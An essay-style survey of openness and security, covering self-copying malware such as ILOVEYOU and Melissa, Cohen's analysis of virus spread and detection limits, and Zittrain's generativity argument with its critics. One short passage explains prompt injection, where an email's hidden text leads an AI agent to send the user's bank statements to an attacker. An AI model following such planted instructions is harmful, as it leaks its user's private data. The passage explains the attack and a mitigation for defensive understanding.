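# Security risks of openness in networked and generative systems

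## Kinds of openness and kinds of self-copying program

In computer security, openness is a system's readiness to accept connections, data, code or changes from parties nobody has vetted. The internet and the personal computer developed as open systems. Anyone could connect a machine to the network, or write a program and pass it to millions of strangers, without permission from the engineers who designed either. Viruses and worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread by the same routes because they also need machines that will accept and run outside code. AI systems that read web pages and email for their users have recently added another route, because text from a stranger can change what these systems do.

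People use "open" in at least five senses, and a system can be open in one sense but closed in another.

### Five things that people call open

In the first kind of openness, a machine accepts connections from other computers. A program on it waits for messages and replies to whoever sends one. Mail servers more or less have to work this way, since one that took mail only from known senders would be much less useful. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) describes an older example, finger, which let people look up another user's full name, login name or telephone number. The finger server ran in the background, accepted a connection from any remote program, read one line of input and sent back whatever matched.

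A platform can also be open to code, meaning it runs programs from anyone. In *The Generative Pattern*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008) points out that the designers of Windows, the Mac's operating system and Unix deliberately left their products incomplete so that users could install third-party software. A store display locked into "kiosk mode" contains much the same hardware as a personal computer but only cycles through its slides.

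Another kind of openness is published source code, the text that programmers write and that other software turns into something a machine can run. When its owners publish it, outsiders can study it and, under most such licenses, change it. Zittrain gives two examples showing that a system can have published source code without being open to outsiders' programs, and vice versa. Microsoft does not regularly show outside programmers the source of Windows, yet a Windows PC will run almost anything they write. The TiVo, a television recorder, runs on Linux, whose source anyone can read, but it is nearly impossible to make the box run a program that TiVo has not designated for it.

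Publishing a model's weights is a newer kind of openness. An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has adjusted and that determine what the model produces. A model is called open-weight if its developer posts the weights for download, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. Published weights only partly resemble published source code. A competent programmer can work out most of what source code does by reading it, whereas researchers can so far read only a small part of a large model's weights. A developer can also publish the weights and keep the training data private.

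The last case is an AI agent that reads text written by anyone, for example by opening its user's email or browsing the web. It doesn't need to be open to connections, because it fetches the text itself.

Publishing source code or model weights differs somewhat from the other kinds of openness, in which a system accepts connections, code or text from outside. Someone who downloads a published copy can alter only that copy. Any danger is indirect, because an attacker may study the code for flaws or remove a model's safeguards and use the model.

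Calling a computer "open" is uninformative without saying what it is open to. An office laptop running Windows, for example, is closed to connections if its firewall refuses all those that begin outside, but open to code if its user can install any software. The source of its operating system is private, though the source of its browser may be public. The user may also have downloaded an open-weight model, but the openness of the weights doesn't determine who can access her files. If she uses an assistant that answers her email, anyone who knows her address can put text in front of it, despite the firewall. If her employer then restricts the laptop to approved programs, it becomes closed to code but remains just as open to text.

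### Flaws, and the programs that use them

A vulnerability, as Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it, is a weakness that someone could use to violate a system's security policy. It may lie in the design, in the implementation or in the way people operate and manage the system. The finger server had one of the implementation sort. It copied the incoming line into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the line's length, so an overlong line spilled over and changed what the program did next. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, here the overlong line. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. (The Morris worm of 1988 got into machines through this flaw, among others.)

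Most systems have vulnerabilities, but Shirey does not conclude that such systems are too flawed to use. A vulnerability may be tolerable if it is very hard to exploit or if exploiting it would gain an attacker little. It is more worrying when it is well understood, easy to attack and present in something that a wide range of people use, because somebody will then probably have a motive to attack. Popularity therefore adds to the risk, even though it is not a defect in the software.

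The three classic kinds of malicious software, or malware, are viruses, worms and Trojan horses. A virus inserts a copy of itself into another program, called its host, and runs only when someone runs that program. A worm is a complete program that runs independently and puts working copies of itself on other machines across a network. A Trojan horse appears useful but has a hidden harmful function. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, add that a Trojan horse does not replicate, so it spreads only as far as people or other programs carry it. In this literature, "host" can mean either the program that carries a virus or the machine that carries any infection.

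The distinction between viruses and worms is old. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) drew it in nearly the same words a year after the Morris worm, and Fred Cohen had formally defined the virus in 1983. The name "worm" comes from the tapeworms in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox PARC borrowed it for programs they built in the late 1970s, which spread across a network of cooperating machines to do useful work. According to Spafford, some people objected to calling the 1988 program a worm because it was destructive and worms were not.

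That objection lost, but it was right that copying and harming are separate functions. Whatever a self-copying program does besides copying itself is its payload, such as opening the machine to remote control or using it to relay spam. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that by far the most common payload was a missing or broken one. This is because a worm can spread with a bug in its payload but usually not with one in its copying code. Even a worm with no payload can do damage through the traffic and load its copies create.

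### A program that mails itself and waits for a click

The ILOVEYOU program does not fit these definitions neatly. On May 4, 2000, computer users in many countries received an email with the subject line ILOVEYOU and an attachment that looked like a love letter but was a small program. Some mail programs ran such attachments automatically, as Bishop (2000) explains in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm*. On other machines, nothing happened until the recipient clicked on the attachment. Once running, the program mailed itself to the people in the user's address books and replaced various files with copies of itself. By the evening of May 8, CERT/CC (2000), a computer-security response center at Carnegie Mellon University, had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems.

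Sources disagree on whether ILOVEYOU was a worm. Souppaya and Scarfone would class it as a mass-mailing worm because it arrived as a complete program, not hidden in another file. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines a worm as something that spreads without requiring user interaction, which would exclude ILOVEYOU wherever it needed a click. Spafford thinks it is closer to a Trojan horse for the same reason. Bishop calls it a worm throughout but gives "discretionary Trojan horse" as the formal term. Weaver and colleagues distinguish viruses by their need for "some sort of user action" but still list ILOVEYOU among their worms, and they concede that the line is not very sharp.

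Melissa, a program from the previous year, also mailed itself and needed a person to open an attachment. But its attachment was a Word document containing the malicious code. Once opened, the document infected the template from which Word made new documents, so those carried the code too. CERT/CC (1999) called Melissa a virus, but Szor's *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005) lists both Melissa and ILOVEYOU as mass-mailer worms that the user sets off.

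Whether a program needs a host program is a better test for distinguishing worms from viruses than whether it needs a click. Needing a host depends on how the program is built, which is the same on every machine, while needing a click depends on the recipient's software. By the click test, ILOVEYOU would have been a worm on a machine that ran attachments automatically but not on one that waited for the user to open them. By the host test, ILOVEYOU is a worm and Melissa is a virus that spreads by email.

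Whether a program needs a person to click still greatly affects how fast it spreads. Weaver and colleagues rank worms by how they are activated, and those that must persuade a person are the slowest. The fastest exploit a flaw in a service that is always running, so they start as soon as they arrive. Whether a program needs a host and whether it needs a person are separate questions, and much of the confusion in the terminology comes from answering both with one word. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organizations not to spend much effort on the labels, since most malware now mixes methods and the response is largely the same. That seems right for a team cleaning up an office network, but it is less helpful for understanding why one outbreak took hours and another took days.

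### Two meanings of "generative"

Zittrain uses "generativity" for a system's capacity to produce "unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences." His main examples are the personal computer and the internet, because outsiders can build on them in ways their makers never foresaw and share the results. Paper meets most of his criteria, while an airplane barely qualifies. He says generative tools are not always better than "sterile" ones, because an appliance with a fixed purpose can be safer and easier to use. He argues more broadly that generativity tends to provoke restrictions on it.

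The word "generative" has a different meaning in "generative AI", where it describes an AI model that produces text, images, code or actions. Such a model may run behind a company's website where no outsider can modify it, which leaves it with little generativity in Zittrain's sense. A Windows PC of 1995 was generative in Zittrain's sense but not in the AI sense. An open-weight model can be generative in both senses, because strangers can retrain it for purposes its developer never considered and share the result. Writers usually use "generativity" for Zittrain's sense and "generative model" for the AI sense.

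### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and follow instructions in ordinary English. It receives both its instructions and the material it is meant to work on as text.

An agent is a language model that reads outside material and acts through tools such as email, files or a browser. A person might ask one to research apartments or answer overnight messages. Access to more accounts and files makes the agent more useful for such tasks, but also increases the amount of information it can leak.

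Prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with overnight email. One message contains text that misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

OpenAI classes this as social engineering, which also includes the ILOVEYOU email that posed as a love letter. Bishop described the ILOVEYOU attachment as data that became a program only when a trusted user took a deliberate step. With an agent, that step can disappear, because reading the message may be enough. Developers can restore it by having the agent ask the user before it sends an email or buys something, as OpenAI often does, but each pause makes the agent less convenient.

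Users faced the same trade-off in 2000. CERT/CC told them that switching off the Windows component that ran scripts would stop the worm, but warned that this might also disable functions they wanted. Bishop considered blocking scripts in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, from reading the address book, but could not tell how that would affect Outlook's usefulness. The worm found its next victims in the address book, but a legitimate script could use the same access to send a newsletter. Bishop also observed that the Netscape browser confined programs from the web to a sandbox, where they could not interfere with the rest of the machine, and that its users were quite happy to work within those limits. In some cases, then, a system can be less exposed and still be useful. Which properties make a system both useful and infectable, and can they be separated?

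## The three conditions that let a virus spread

The properties that let a virus spread are largely the ones that make a shared computer useful, as Fred Cohen argued in *Computer Viruses* (1987). Cohen wrote up much of the work in 1984, when many people typically had accounts on one large machine, and he asked how far a virus could spread if one user planted it. His answer depends on three conditions: sharing, transitivity of information flow, and generality of interpretation.

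Sharing means that information can pass from one user to another. If Bob runs a program that Ann wrote, it runs with Bob's permissions and can change any file that he can. A virus inside it can therefore infect Bob's programs without exploiting any flaw.

Transitivity means that if information can pass from Ann to Bob and from Bob to Carol, it can pass from Ann to Carol, even if Bob doesn't know he is passing it on. This follows from letting people use a general-purpose computer as they wish, because Bob can copy whatever he can read and send it to others.

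Generality of interpretation means that any information can serve as a program if something on the machine treats it as one. For example, a text editor handles a BASIC program as plain text, while the BASIC interpreter runs it as a list of instructions. In Cohen's words, "information only has meaning in its interpretation." A rule that lets users exchange data but not programs is therefore hard to enforce.

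If all three conditions hold, a virus can reach everyone linked to the first infected user by a chain of sharing that starts with that user. This group is called the transitive closure of sharing.

### An example with five users

Suppose five people share a machine. Bob runs programs from Ann and Dan, Carol runs Bob's, and Dan and Eve both run Carol's. That makes five direct links, and a virus can travel along each only from the program's author to the person who runs it.

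| Virus starts with | Direct recipients | Everyone it can reach | Reach if Carol stops running Bob's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | Bob, Carol, Dan, Eve | Bob |
| Bob | Carol | Carol, Dan, Eve | nobody |
| Carol | Dan, Eve | Bob, Dan, Eve | Bob, Dan, Eve |
| Dan | Bob | Bob, Carol, Eve | Bob |
| Eve | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The five links create 13 pairs in which one user can infect another, of a possible 20. A virus of Ann's can reach Eve through Bob and Carol, even if Ann has never heard of Eve. If Carol stops running Bob's programs, the 13 pairs fall to 5, whereas removing any other single link would leave 9. The link from Bob to Carol matters most because without it, a virus that starts with Ann, Bob or Dan can get no further than Bob. But Carol would lose Bob's programs, along with anything of Ann's or Dan's that he had been passing on.

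### Isolation and fixed-purpose machines

Cutting every link gives complete protection. Cohen called this isolationism and concluded that it was the only policy anyone could prove safe, but he thought it "unacceptable if we wish to benefit from the work of others."

Another way to stop a virus from spreading is to let users exchange any information but prevent it from altering a program or affecting a decision. A system that can only display files is safe for this reason, though useless to anyone who wants to write software. Cohen thought electronic mail could work this way, provided that no information flowed automatically from the mail system into other applications. But mail programs came to open attachments in Word or a script interpreter, which allowed Melissa and ILOVEYOU to spread. Virus Bulletin (2000), a trade journal, classed 71.4% of virus reports as scripts and 22.4% as macros,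 which are small programs stored inside documents. An AI agent that acts on its user's email has the same problem even with plain text, because the text can affect the agent's decisions.

In *Virology 101*, a 1989 paper from Bell Laboratories, Douglas McIlroy traced viruses to the stored-program computer, which keeps programs and data in the same memory. He used only ordinary Unix commands to write a virus that fits in 150 bytes. The same thing is possible on any programmable computer whose file system holds both programs and data, so he did not blame Unix. He called viruses "a corollary of universality", where universality is the ability of one machine to carry out any computation.

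McIlroy recognized limits to what a virus can infect on such a machine. Programs at one level cannot infect a lower level that they have no means of changing. An operating system that loads from a read-only device and has its own protected memory is safe from the programs its users run, though those programs can still infect one another. He attributed the severity of some PC viruses largely to the lack of any separation between levels, since any machine-language program on those PCs could change any part of the system.

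Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, dispute the link between viruses and universality. A program can reproduce its own text even in a language too weak for general computation. A fully general language can also be designed so that its programs cannot output the symbols they are written in, and therefore cannot copy themselves. They argue that a virus needs the power to change which program a familiar name refers to. A calculator or personal organizer never allows this. A general-purpose computer could save every changed file under a new version number, so that no virus could alter a program unobserved. This protection would work only if users saw the numbers, and many systems hide them by opening the latest version automatically.

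They also warn against relying on write protection. A write-protected program may still read a data file to determine which program to start, and a virus can change that file. Even so, their argument suggests that a virus does not need full generality of interpretation to spread. Cohen had left open whether a machine could do more than a fixed set of tasks and still resist infection.

### Limiting how far information travels

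Cohen thought the practical option was to keep general-purpose machines and some sharing, but limit how far information can travel. The simplest method is to divide users into groups with no path between them. Putting Ann and Bob in one group and Carol, Dan and Eve in another means cutting two links, from Bob to Carol and from Dan to Bob. Only three of the 13 pairs remain, and no virus can leave the group it starts in. The effect is the same as giving each group its own computer. The protection fails if someone belongs to both groups at once, which Cohen found was often possible for users of military systems.

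Looser barriers can also work, with some luck. According to McIlroy, AT&T escaped the Morris worm because the people who ran its network gateway had refused to use the software the worm exploited. Some computers behind the gateway did run that software, but the worm could not reach them directly.

Military systems also had rules for moving information between levels. The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrets. Users cannot read anything above their own security level or write to a lower one, so information can only move up. A virus that starts at the bottom can therefore still reach the levels above. The Biba model protects integrity, meaning how far people can trust the information. Users cannot read anything of lower integrity than their own level or write to a higher one, so information can only move down. If a system uses the same divisions for both models, no information can pass between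 levels. That stops viruses at every boundary, but nobody can write a program for the whole system to use. Cohen noticed that under Bell-LaPadula alone, the programmers whose work everyone runs must work at the lowest security level, even though they need to be the most trusted.

Cohen's "flow distance" policy keeps the links but limits how many times information can change hands. Each time information is shared, its distance goes up by one. A program's output takes the largest distance among its inputs, and anything above a set threshold becomes unusable. In Cohen's example, a process at distance 2 receives a file at distance 8. Sharing raises the file's distance to 9, so the process and everything it produces afterward have a distance of at least 9.

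With a threshold of 1, a virus from Ann reaches Bob and stops there, because any program it infected would reach Carol at distance 2. This threshold reduces the 13 pairs to the 5 direct ones, while a threshold of 2 would allow 10. The benefit disappears if everyone shares directly with everyone else. The policy can also block harmless work. If Bob runs one of Ann's programs and then creates something unrelated in the same process, his new work still has distance 1. It would reach Carol at distance 2, so she cannot use it.

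A system that lists every user who has affected each file can apply finer rules. For example, Carol could accept Dan's work only if Bob had certified it. But tracing exactly which information influenced which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical systems have to estimate, and a cautious one will mark some clean work as suspect. Cohen argued that such a system becomes less and less usable for sharing until it ends in isolation.

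That last step is less certain than the rest of his analysis. An administrator who has checked a program can restore its standing, and Cohen suggested testing and verification for this purpose. But checking every program by hand takes a lot of work, and automatic checking has limits.

### Why no detector is always right

Cohen proved that virus detection is undecidable, which means that no detector can always finish and correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. For any proposed detector, one can write a program that runs the detector on its own code, infects another program if the answer is "clean", and does nothing more if the answer is "virus". Either answer is wrong, because the program infects only when the detector calls it clean.

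Thimbleby and colleagues object that this proof is not really about viruses, because it would work equally well if the program set a number to zero instead of infecting something. They are right, but this makes the limit broader. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same result with a program that contains a definite infection. Evans takes any program, redirects its writing to temporary copies of files so that it cannot infect anything permanent, and adds an infection that starts when the program finishes. The combination is a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

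Cohen concluded that precise detection of viruses by their behavior was undecidable too. Viruses use the same services as legitimate software. A compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can run, may compile a new version of itself and so count as a virus under Cohen's definition. A virus may also wait for a particular input before it acts, so predicting its behavior again requires analyzing its text. Evans sees no theoretical reason why software that monitors a program and blocks certain changes to files could not work perfectly. This is compatible with Cohen's conclusion because the monitor only has to stop an infection as it happens, without predicting it. Someone must still define which changes are malicious without also blocking the compiler.

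The proof also allows detectors that are right nearly all the time. A detector can avoid every false alarm by calling all programs clean, or catch every virus by flagging all programs. Vendors choose something in between, much as Cohen proposed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). His sample virus put a number in the first line of each file it infected, so a scanner could find it by looking for that number. The virus's author could defeat the scanner by changing one digit.

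Cohen believed that for any particular virus, some scheme could detect it. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post by Juan Tapiador, explains how David Chess and Steve White qualified this in 2000. They described a virus that can change part of itself as it spreads. For any proposed detector, one of the virus's possible forms contains that detector and does the opposite of what it predicts. Even if a scanner's makers have a copy of this virus to study, the scanner can't catch every form of it without also flagging some harmless programs.

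All these proofs assume unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle run a program until it stopped or the machine returned to an earlier state. But Evans points out that this is hopeless in practice, because a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states.

### Tests on working systems

Cohen thought of testing a virus on November 3, 1983, for a weekly security seminar. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how he wrote one in eight hours for a VAX computer running Unix. He hid it in a new program that drew pictures of the file system and offered the program to users on the system's bulletin board. The administrators had agreed to the experiment. The virus did no damage, and Cohen triggered each infection by hand to keep it under control.

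In each of five attacks, the attacker gained full rights to the system in under an hour. The fastest attack took less than 5 minutes, and the average was under 30. Even people who knew about the attack ran infected programs. After hearing the results, the administrators banned further security experiments, which also blocked a plan to add records that could have helped trace viruses.

In July 1984, Cohen arranged a test on a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules. The attacker, who had never used that kind of machine, achieved the first infection after 18 hours of work. After 26 hours, about ten people watched the virus spread from one user to another and from one security level to a higher one. The virus exploited no bug, because the rules permit information to move to higher security levels, so the test is good evidence that the rules allow infection. Each infection took about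 20 seconds, but the machine had no ordinary users at the time, so the test gives little idea of how fast a virus would spread in normal use.

Cohen then measured sharing on Unix systems and estimated how a virus would spread. A few users accounted for most of the sharing, and some of them surprised the main administrator. On one system, a virus starting from one of five system accounts would reach 160 users on average, in about a minute once they had logged in. A virus starting from one of seven ordinary users would reach 24 in about ten hours. Ordinary users could speed up the spread by offering a program on the bulletin board, since administrators tended to try new programs as soon as they appeared.

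This pattern suggests that protecting a few heavily connected users would slow a virus greatly and be less disruptive than isolation, just as removing the link from Bob to Carol did more than removing any other. Cohen recommended that administrators use separate accounts for everyday work. He estimated that simple changes like this could slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without making the system less useful.

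### How likely and how fast

The main objection to Cohen's analysis is that it concerns what can happen, not how likely it is or how long it takes. The best early evidence for this objection comes from IBM, where White, Kephart and Chess (1995, *Computer Viruses*) followed several hundred thousand PCs for six years. Thousands of viruses existed for DOS, the usual PC operating system of the period, but fewer than 10% appeared in a real incident in this population. Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in the final year. Although PC users shared disks freely and their machines would run almost anything, even successful viruses took months or years to become widespread, and the most common ones affected only a small percentage of computers.

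*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) uses a model borrowed from the study of disease. Each day an infected machine has some chance of infecting another, and some chance that its owner will discover and remove the virus. If removal outpaces infection, the virus dies out, which the paper gives as part of the reason so few known viruses appeared in real incidents. A virus that does spread may still grow slowly if people mostly swap disks within small circles, since many of the machines it reaches already have it.

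Changes in everyday computing can also stop a virus from spreading. Brain, one of the first DOS viruses, infected only the part of a diskette from which a PC starts up. It spread well while most PCs started from diskettes but became rare once they had hard disks. Forecasts that ignored rates of spread could be badly wrong. Some predicted that the Michelangelo virus, which was set to overwrite data on March 6, 1992, would affect millions of systems. White and colleagues estimated that about as many hard disks would fail that day from ordinary hardware faults as would be hit by the virus.

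The objection is correct about Cohen's theory, which identifies the users a virus can reach but not how quickly it reaches them. Cohen named the speed of spread through the world's computers as the most important open question. But the IBM figures come from a period when PC viruses traveled mainly on diskettes that people carried between machines. ILOVEYOU, which traveled by email, spread widely within days. Spread depends on the paths between users and on how often and how automatically information moves along them.

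Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without closing any path if they clean machines faster than the virus infects new ones. Cohen had seen that this is difficult on a running system, because a cleaned program can catch the virus again from one that nobody has cleaned yet. Defenders often had months to catch up when viruses spread by diskette, but a few days at most when they spread by email.

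## Generativity: the argument that openness to outside code invites its own closure

Cohen rejected isolation because people would lose the benefit of each other's work, but Jonathan Zittrain feared that they would accept that loss. In *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2006) predicted that users tired of malware would give up computers that run anyone's programs and buy devices that run only what the manufacturer allows. He developed the argument in a 2008 book, *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*.

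### What makes a system generative

A system is generative, in Zittrain's sense, if outsiders can build on it in ways its makers never foresaw. The 2006 article names four features that make a system more generative. Leverage is the amount of effort a system saves. Adaptability is the range of further uses people can find for it. A plowshare, for example, saves much labor but has few uses besides planting. Ease of mastery is how readily people learn to use and modify the system, and accessibility is how easily they can obtain it and the information they need.

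*The Generative Pattern*, a chapter of the book, adds transferability, which is how easily one person's changes reach other people. Someone who writes a program for a PC can send it to millions of people who don't know how it works, but when someone wires a new gadget from an electronics kit, other owners of the kit have to wire their own.

Transferability probably matters most for security, since a harmful change travels as easily as a useful one. Leverage also helps attackers. An operating system does most of the work for whoever writes a program, so a virus may need only a few lines of code. (Ryan Calo, another law professor, later extended the idea of generativity to robots.)

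### The argument in six premises

Zittrain's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. PCs and the internet owe much of their value to contributions that nobody vetted.
2. The channel that carries those contributions also carries malware.
3. Early hackers mostly held back from doing damage, but infected machines have since become a business.
4. Users will come to prefer safety to openness.
5. They will move to locked devices, and manufacturers and regulators will encourage them.
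6. Innovation will suffer, because programs by unknown authors will no longer reach a large audience.

### The value of strangers' programs

Zittrain's best example of an unvetted contribution is VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, which Dan Bricklin released for the Apple II in 1979. Apple had no part in it and did not know it was on sale when Apple II sales shot up. Zittrain argues that ordinary market research can miss such products, because people used to adding machines may not know that they want a spreadsheet. On an open machine, someone who does want one can write it. Dedicated word processors lost to PCs running word-processing software despite a head start of decades.

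Few critics dispute that this openness was valuable. Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010), in *Dr. Generative*, call generativity the best available theory of what makes the internet special, but they complain that Zittrain never shows how to measure it. He lists five features, then sorts products into generative and sterile largely by instinct. For example, Google Docs does well on all five, but Zittrain objects to Google Maps because one company controls it centrally, and that objection would apply to Google Docs too.

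Grimmelmann and Ohm also question Zittrain's two main examples. Zittrain contrasts the Apple II, which invited tinkering, with the first iPhone, which accepted no added programs. But the Apple II succeeded partly because it restricted its owners' freedom. Owners of the earlier Altair had to solder their computers together, while the Apple II came assembled, with a fixed design that let hobbyists start programming at once. The iPhone had a full web browser, was easy to learn and soon became affordable, so Grimmelmann and Ohm credit it with three of Zittrain's five features of generativity.

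They conclude that every design restricts some kinds of change to make others easier, so a system only needs to be "generative enough." This is a serious problem for using the theory to make policy. If a restriction at one level can increase invention at another, policymakers cannot conclude that users are worse off overall just because a device is locked in some respect.

### One channel for data and code

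Zittrain (2008) introduces the second premise in *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* by describing how hackers discovered that a toy whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal could play the tone AT&T's telephone network used to mark a line as idle. They could blow it into the phone to make free long-distance calls. AT&T fixed this by separating the signals that controlled the network from the conversations it carried. CompuServe, an online service of the 1980s, kept a similar separation. Its subscribers' computers exchanged data but not programs with the company's machines, so a worm like Morris's could not have spread there in the same way.

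The internet has no comparable fix, because installing programs from far away is one of its main uses. A rule that connections may carry data but not code would block most new software as well as worms. It would also be hard to enforce, as Cohen had recognized.

But some malware depends on freedoms that few users would miss. Grimmelmann and Ohm compare two programming languages, C and Java. C lets a program write to almost any part of a computer's memory, which makes it easy to create overflows like the one in the finger server by accident. Java avoids such errors by restricting access to memory, which gives programmers less control but still lets strangers write whatever applications they like.

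Safer programming languages do not help when users install the harmful program themselves. Zittrain gives the example of VNC, a free program for controlling a computer remotely. He used it to reach his own machines in two countries, but someone who borrowed a computer for a minute could install the same program to spy on its owner. Nobody can tell the two cases apart by examining the code, because the difference is in what the owner knows and has agreed to.

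### From pranks to a business

After the Morris worm, which opens Zittrain's chapter on security, the internet had surprisingly few disasters. He credits a hacker culture that disapproved of destruction and the professional administrators who looked after most connected machines. Home users connected only briefly, by dial-up, and, above all, nobody made money by infecting computers.

By 2007, criminals were assembling botnets, networks of infected PCs that obey remote instructions, and using them to send spam or to overload a gambling site until its owner paid. The going rate for such an attack was reputedly about $50,000 a day. In 2003, a researcher put a PC online that appeared to relay other people's traffic. Spammers' worms found it within nine hours. Sixty-six hours later, the researcher had recorded attempts to send 229,468 different messages to about 3.4 million recipients.

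The number of infected PCs is much less clear. Zittrain cites one estimate of 100 to 150 million, a quarter of all computers on the internet, but also an expert's figure of about 30 million and a scan that counted 6.7 million active at the time. He also gives Mydoom, which dates from 2004, as an example of a harmless virus of the 1990s. He acknowledges Paul Ohm's warning that stories about a few dangerous hackers can lead to overbroad policy, when many breaches come from stolen laptops and careless business practices.

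Zittrain says that criminals who rent out infected machines gain little by destroying them or attracting attention, so he thought a slow accumulation of nuisances more likely than one catastrophic worm. But a well-run botnet can use a PC for months without its owner noticing, and an owner who notices nothing has no reason to give up the PC.

### Were Macs and Linux safer because fewer people used them?

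Many technically minded people thought the answer was simply to stop using Windows. Zittrain replied that attacks on Windows "in part" reflected its dominant market share, and that other systems would attract more attacks as they gained users. A review in New Left Review restated this as the much stronger claim that the scale of attacks reflects only market share.

The weaker claim is sensible. Someone building a botnet for profit gets more machines for the same work by attacking the most common system. Market share would matter even if attackers chose their targets at random. Suppose a worm mails itself to 50 people, of whom five open the attachment. If the worm needs Windows and 95% of recipients have it, each infection produces nearly five more. If it needs a Mac and only 5% have one, about Apple's share at the time, four infections produce only one more and the outbreak dies out. (This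 assumes that Mac owners don't write mainly to each other.)

Zittrain's own figures contradict the stronger claim, that having few machines protects a platform from attack. He reports that the Slammer worm of 2003 infected 90% of a particular kind of Microsoft server, or about 120,000 machines, within ten minutes. Apple's 5% of a market of hundreds of millions of PCs was far more machines than that. Their small number did not protect the servers, which all had the same flaw and accepted connections from strangers.

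Later events also support a mixed explanation. As Macs became more popular, they attracted larger attacks, including the Flashback malware that infected some 600,000 of them in 2012. Yet iPhones have had little mass infection despite having more than a billion users, although governments and others have broken into selected ones with expensive spyware. Android, which uses the Linux kernel, has had more trouble with malware than the iPhone. It has more users but fewer restrictions on installing programs, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of popularity from that of openness.

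### Would people choose locked devices?

Zittrain thought that buyers could each act reasonably in choosing a locked device and still leave everyone worse off. People buy a computer for the tasks they already have in mind, and few consider programs that nobody has written yet. They also overlook how PCs benefit people who use other devices. If TiVo restricts its video recorders too much, customers can switch to free software that records television on a PC. This "safety valve," as Zittrain called it, restrains the makers of locked devices, but it disappears if too few people keep a PC.

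In *The Theory of Generativity*, Post accepts most of the argument but doubts that locked devices would replace open ones. Adding 500 million locked TiVos to a network of 400 million open PCs does not make the PCs less generative. Adam Thierer, whose criticism Grimmelmann and Ohm discuss, likewise expected people to use both kinds of device. *New Left Review* asked whether any of this mattered, since hobbyists would presumably keep tinkering whatever the shops sold.

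Zittrain's reply to the point about hobbyists is fairly strong. VisiCalc changed computing because ordinary owners could run it, and a hobbyist whose program works only on other hobbyists' machines can't reach those owners. Post's objection is harder to answer because it depends on whether people stop using PCs, which is an empirical question.

Users in 2008 also showed little sign of valuing safety as much as the argument requires. Zittrain cites a 2005 study in which 81% of home computers lacked basic protection such as current antivirus software or an effective firewall. He takes this as evidence of danger, but it also suggests that most owners were not very worried.

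Manufacturers can have reasons to lock a device that have nothing to do with malware. Microsoft lost money on every Xbox 360 console and earned it back from games, whose makers needed a license and paid Microsoft a share of their profits. It would have wanted to control what ran on the console even if malware had not existed. Dash (2026) describes a similar motive in podcasting, where Spotify and Netflix use their market power to push creators from an open format into proprietary ones. Security may therefore be only one cause of closure, and perhaps not the main one.

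### Remedies that rely on users

Zittrain wanted to keep PCs open by making mistakes easier to undo and helping users share what they learned. His model was Wikipedia, which lets almost anyone edit an article but keeps every earlier version, so a few clicks can reverse vandalism. In an essay for Boston Review, he proposed giving PCs a similar history of changes and splitting each one into two virtual machines. The "Green" machine would hold trusted software and important documents. The "Red" machine would run anything, and users could press a button to restore it to a safe state.

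The Red/Green PC resembles Cohen's division of users into groups, and it has the same weakness. People would eventually want to move a file from Red to Green, and a virus could come with it. Zittrain recognized this and said the PC would need a checkpoint between the two halves. Someone would also have to decide which programs were safe enough for Green, which is the problem the design was supposed to solve.

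Zittrain proposed basing that decision on data from other users. Volunteers would run a small program that reported what software their PCs had and how often the machines crashed or showed pop-up windows. Before installing something new, a user could see how many people ran it, how long it had been around and whether experts vouched for it. Zittrain's colleagues at Harvard and Oxford released a first version called Herdict. The method would work best against programs that do visible harm over weeks. It would be little use against a worm that spreads in minutes, and a Trojan horse that had already spread widely would look popular.

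A related project, StopBadware, worked with Google from 2006 to identify websites that infected visitors' browsers. Many were legitimate business sites that hackers had broken into. One, which sold fleece jackets, looked and worked as before. Google put a warning beside such sites in its search results but did not remove them. Their traffic collapsed, and owners who had ignored earlier alerts hurried to get their sites cleaned and checked. This is probably the best evidence for Zittrain's approach, although the project relied on the influence of one very large company as well as on volunteers.

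Zittrain also wanted internet providers to screen out some viruses. That conflicts with a strict reading of the end-to-end principle, under which the network carries data and leaves everything else to the computers at its edges. He proposed replacing strict adherence to that principle with a "generativity principle," which would place any change wherever it did least harm to future invention. A little filtering in the network might be worthwhile if it kept users from locking down their PCs.

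van Schewick, in *Do we need a new generativity principle?*, doubts that anyone needs the new rule. The end-to-end arguments, as she reads them, assign functions one at a time and do not ban security from the network. Encryption belongs at the ends, because only the sender and recipient can do it completely. If only the network can stop a flood of traffic from thousands of infected machines, then that job may belong in the network. The practical difference from Zittrain is small, since both would allow some filtering. Her concern is that engineers will discard a useful principle because they think it forbids more than it does.

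Grimmelmann and Ohm object more broadly that the remedies themselves restrict generativity. Even Wikipedia bans some IP addresses and reverses many edits, and its founder had editors suppress news of a reporter's kidnapping for months. They think Wikipedia's methods may be better than Apple's, but that Zittrain needs to explain more clearly why.

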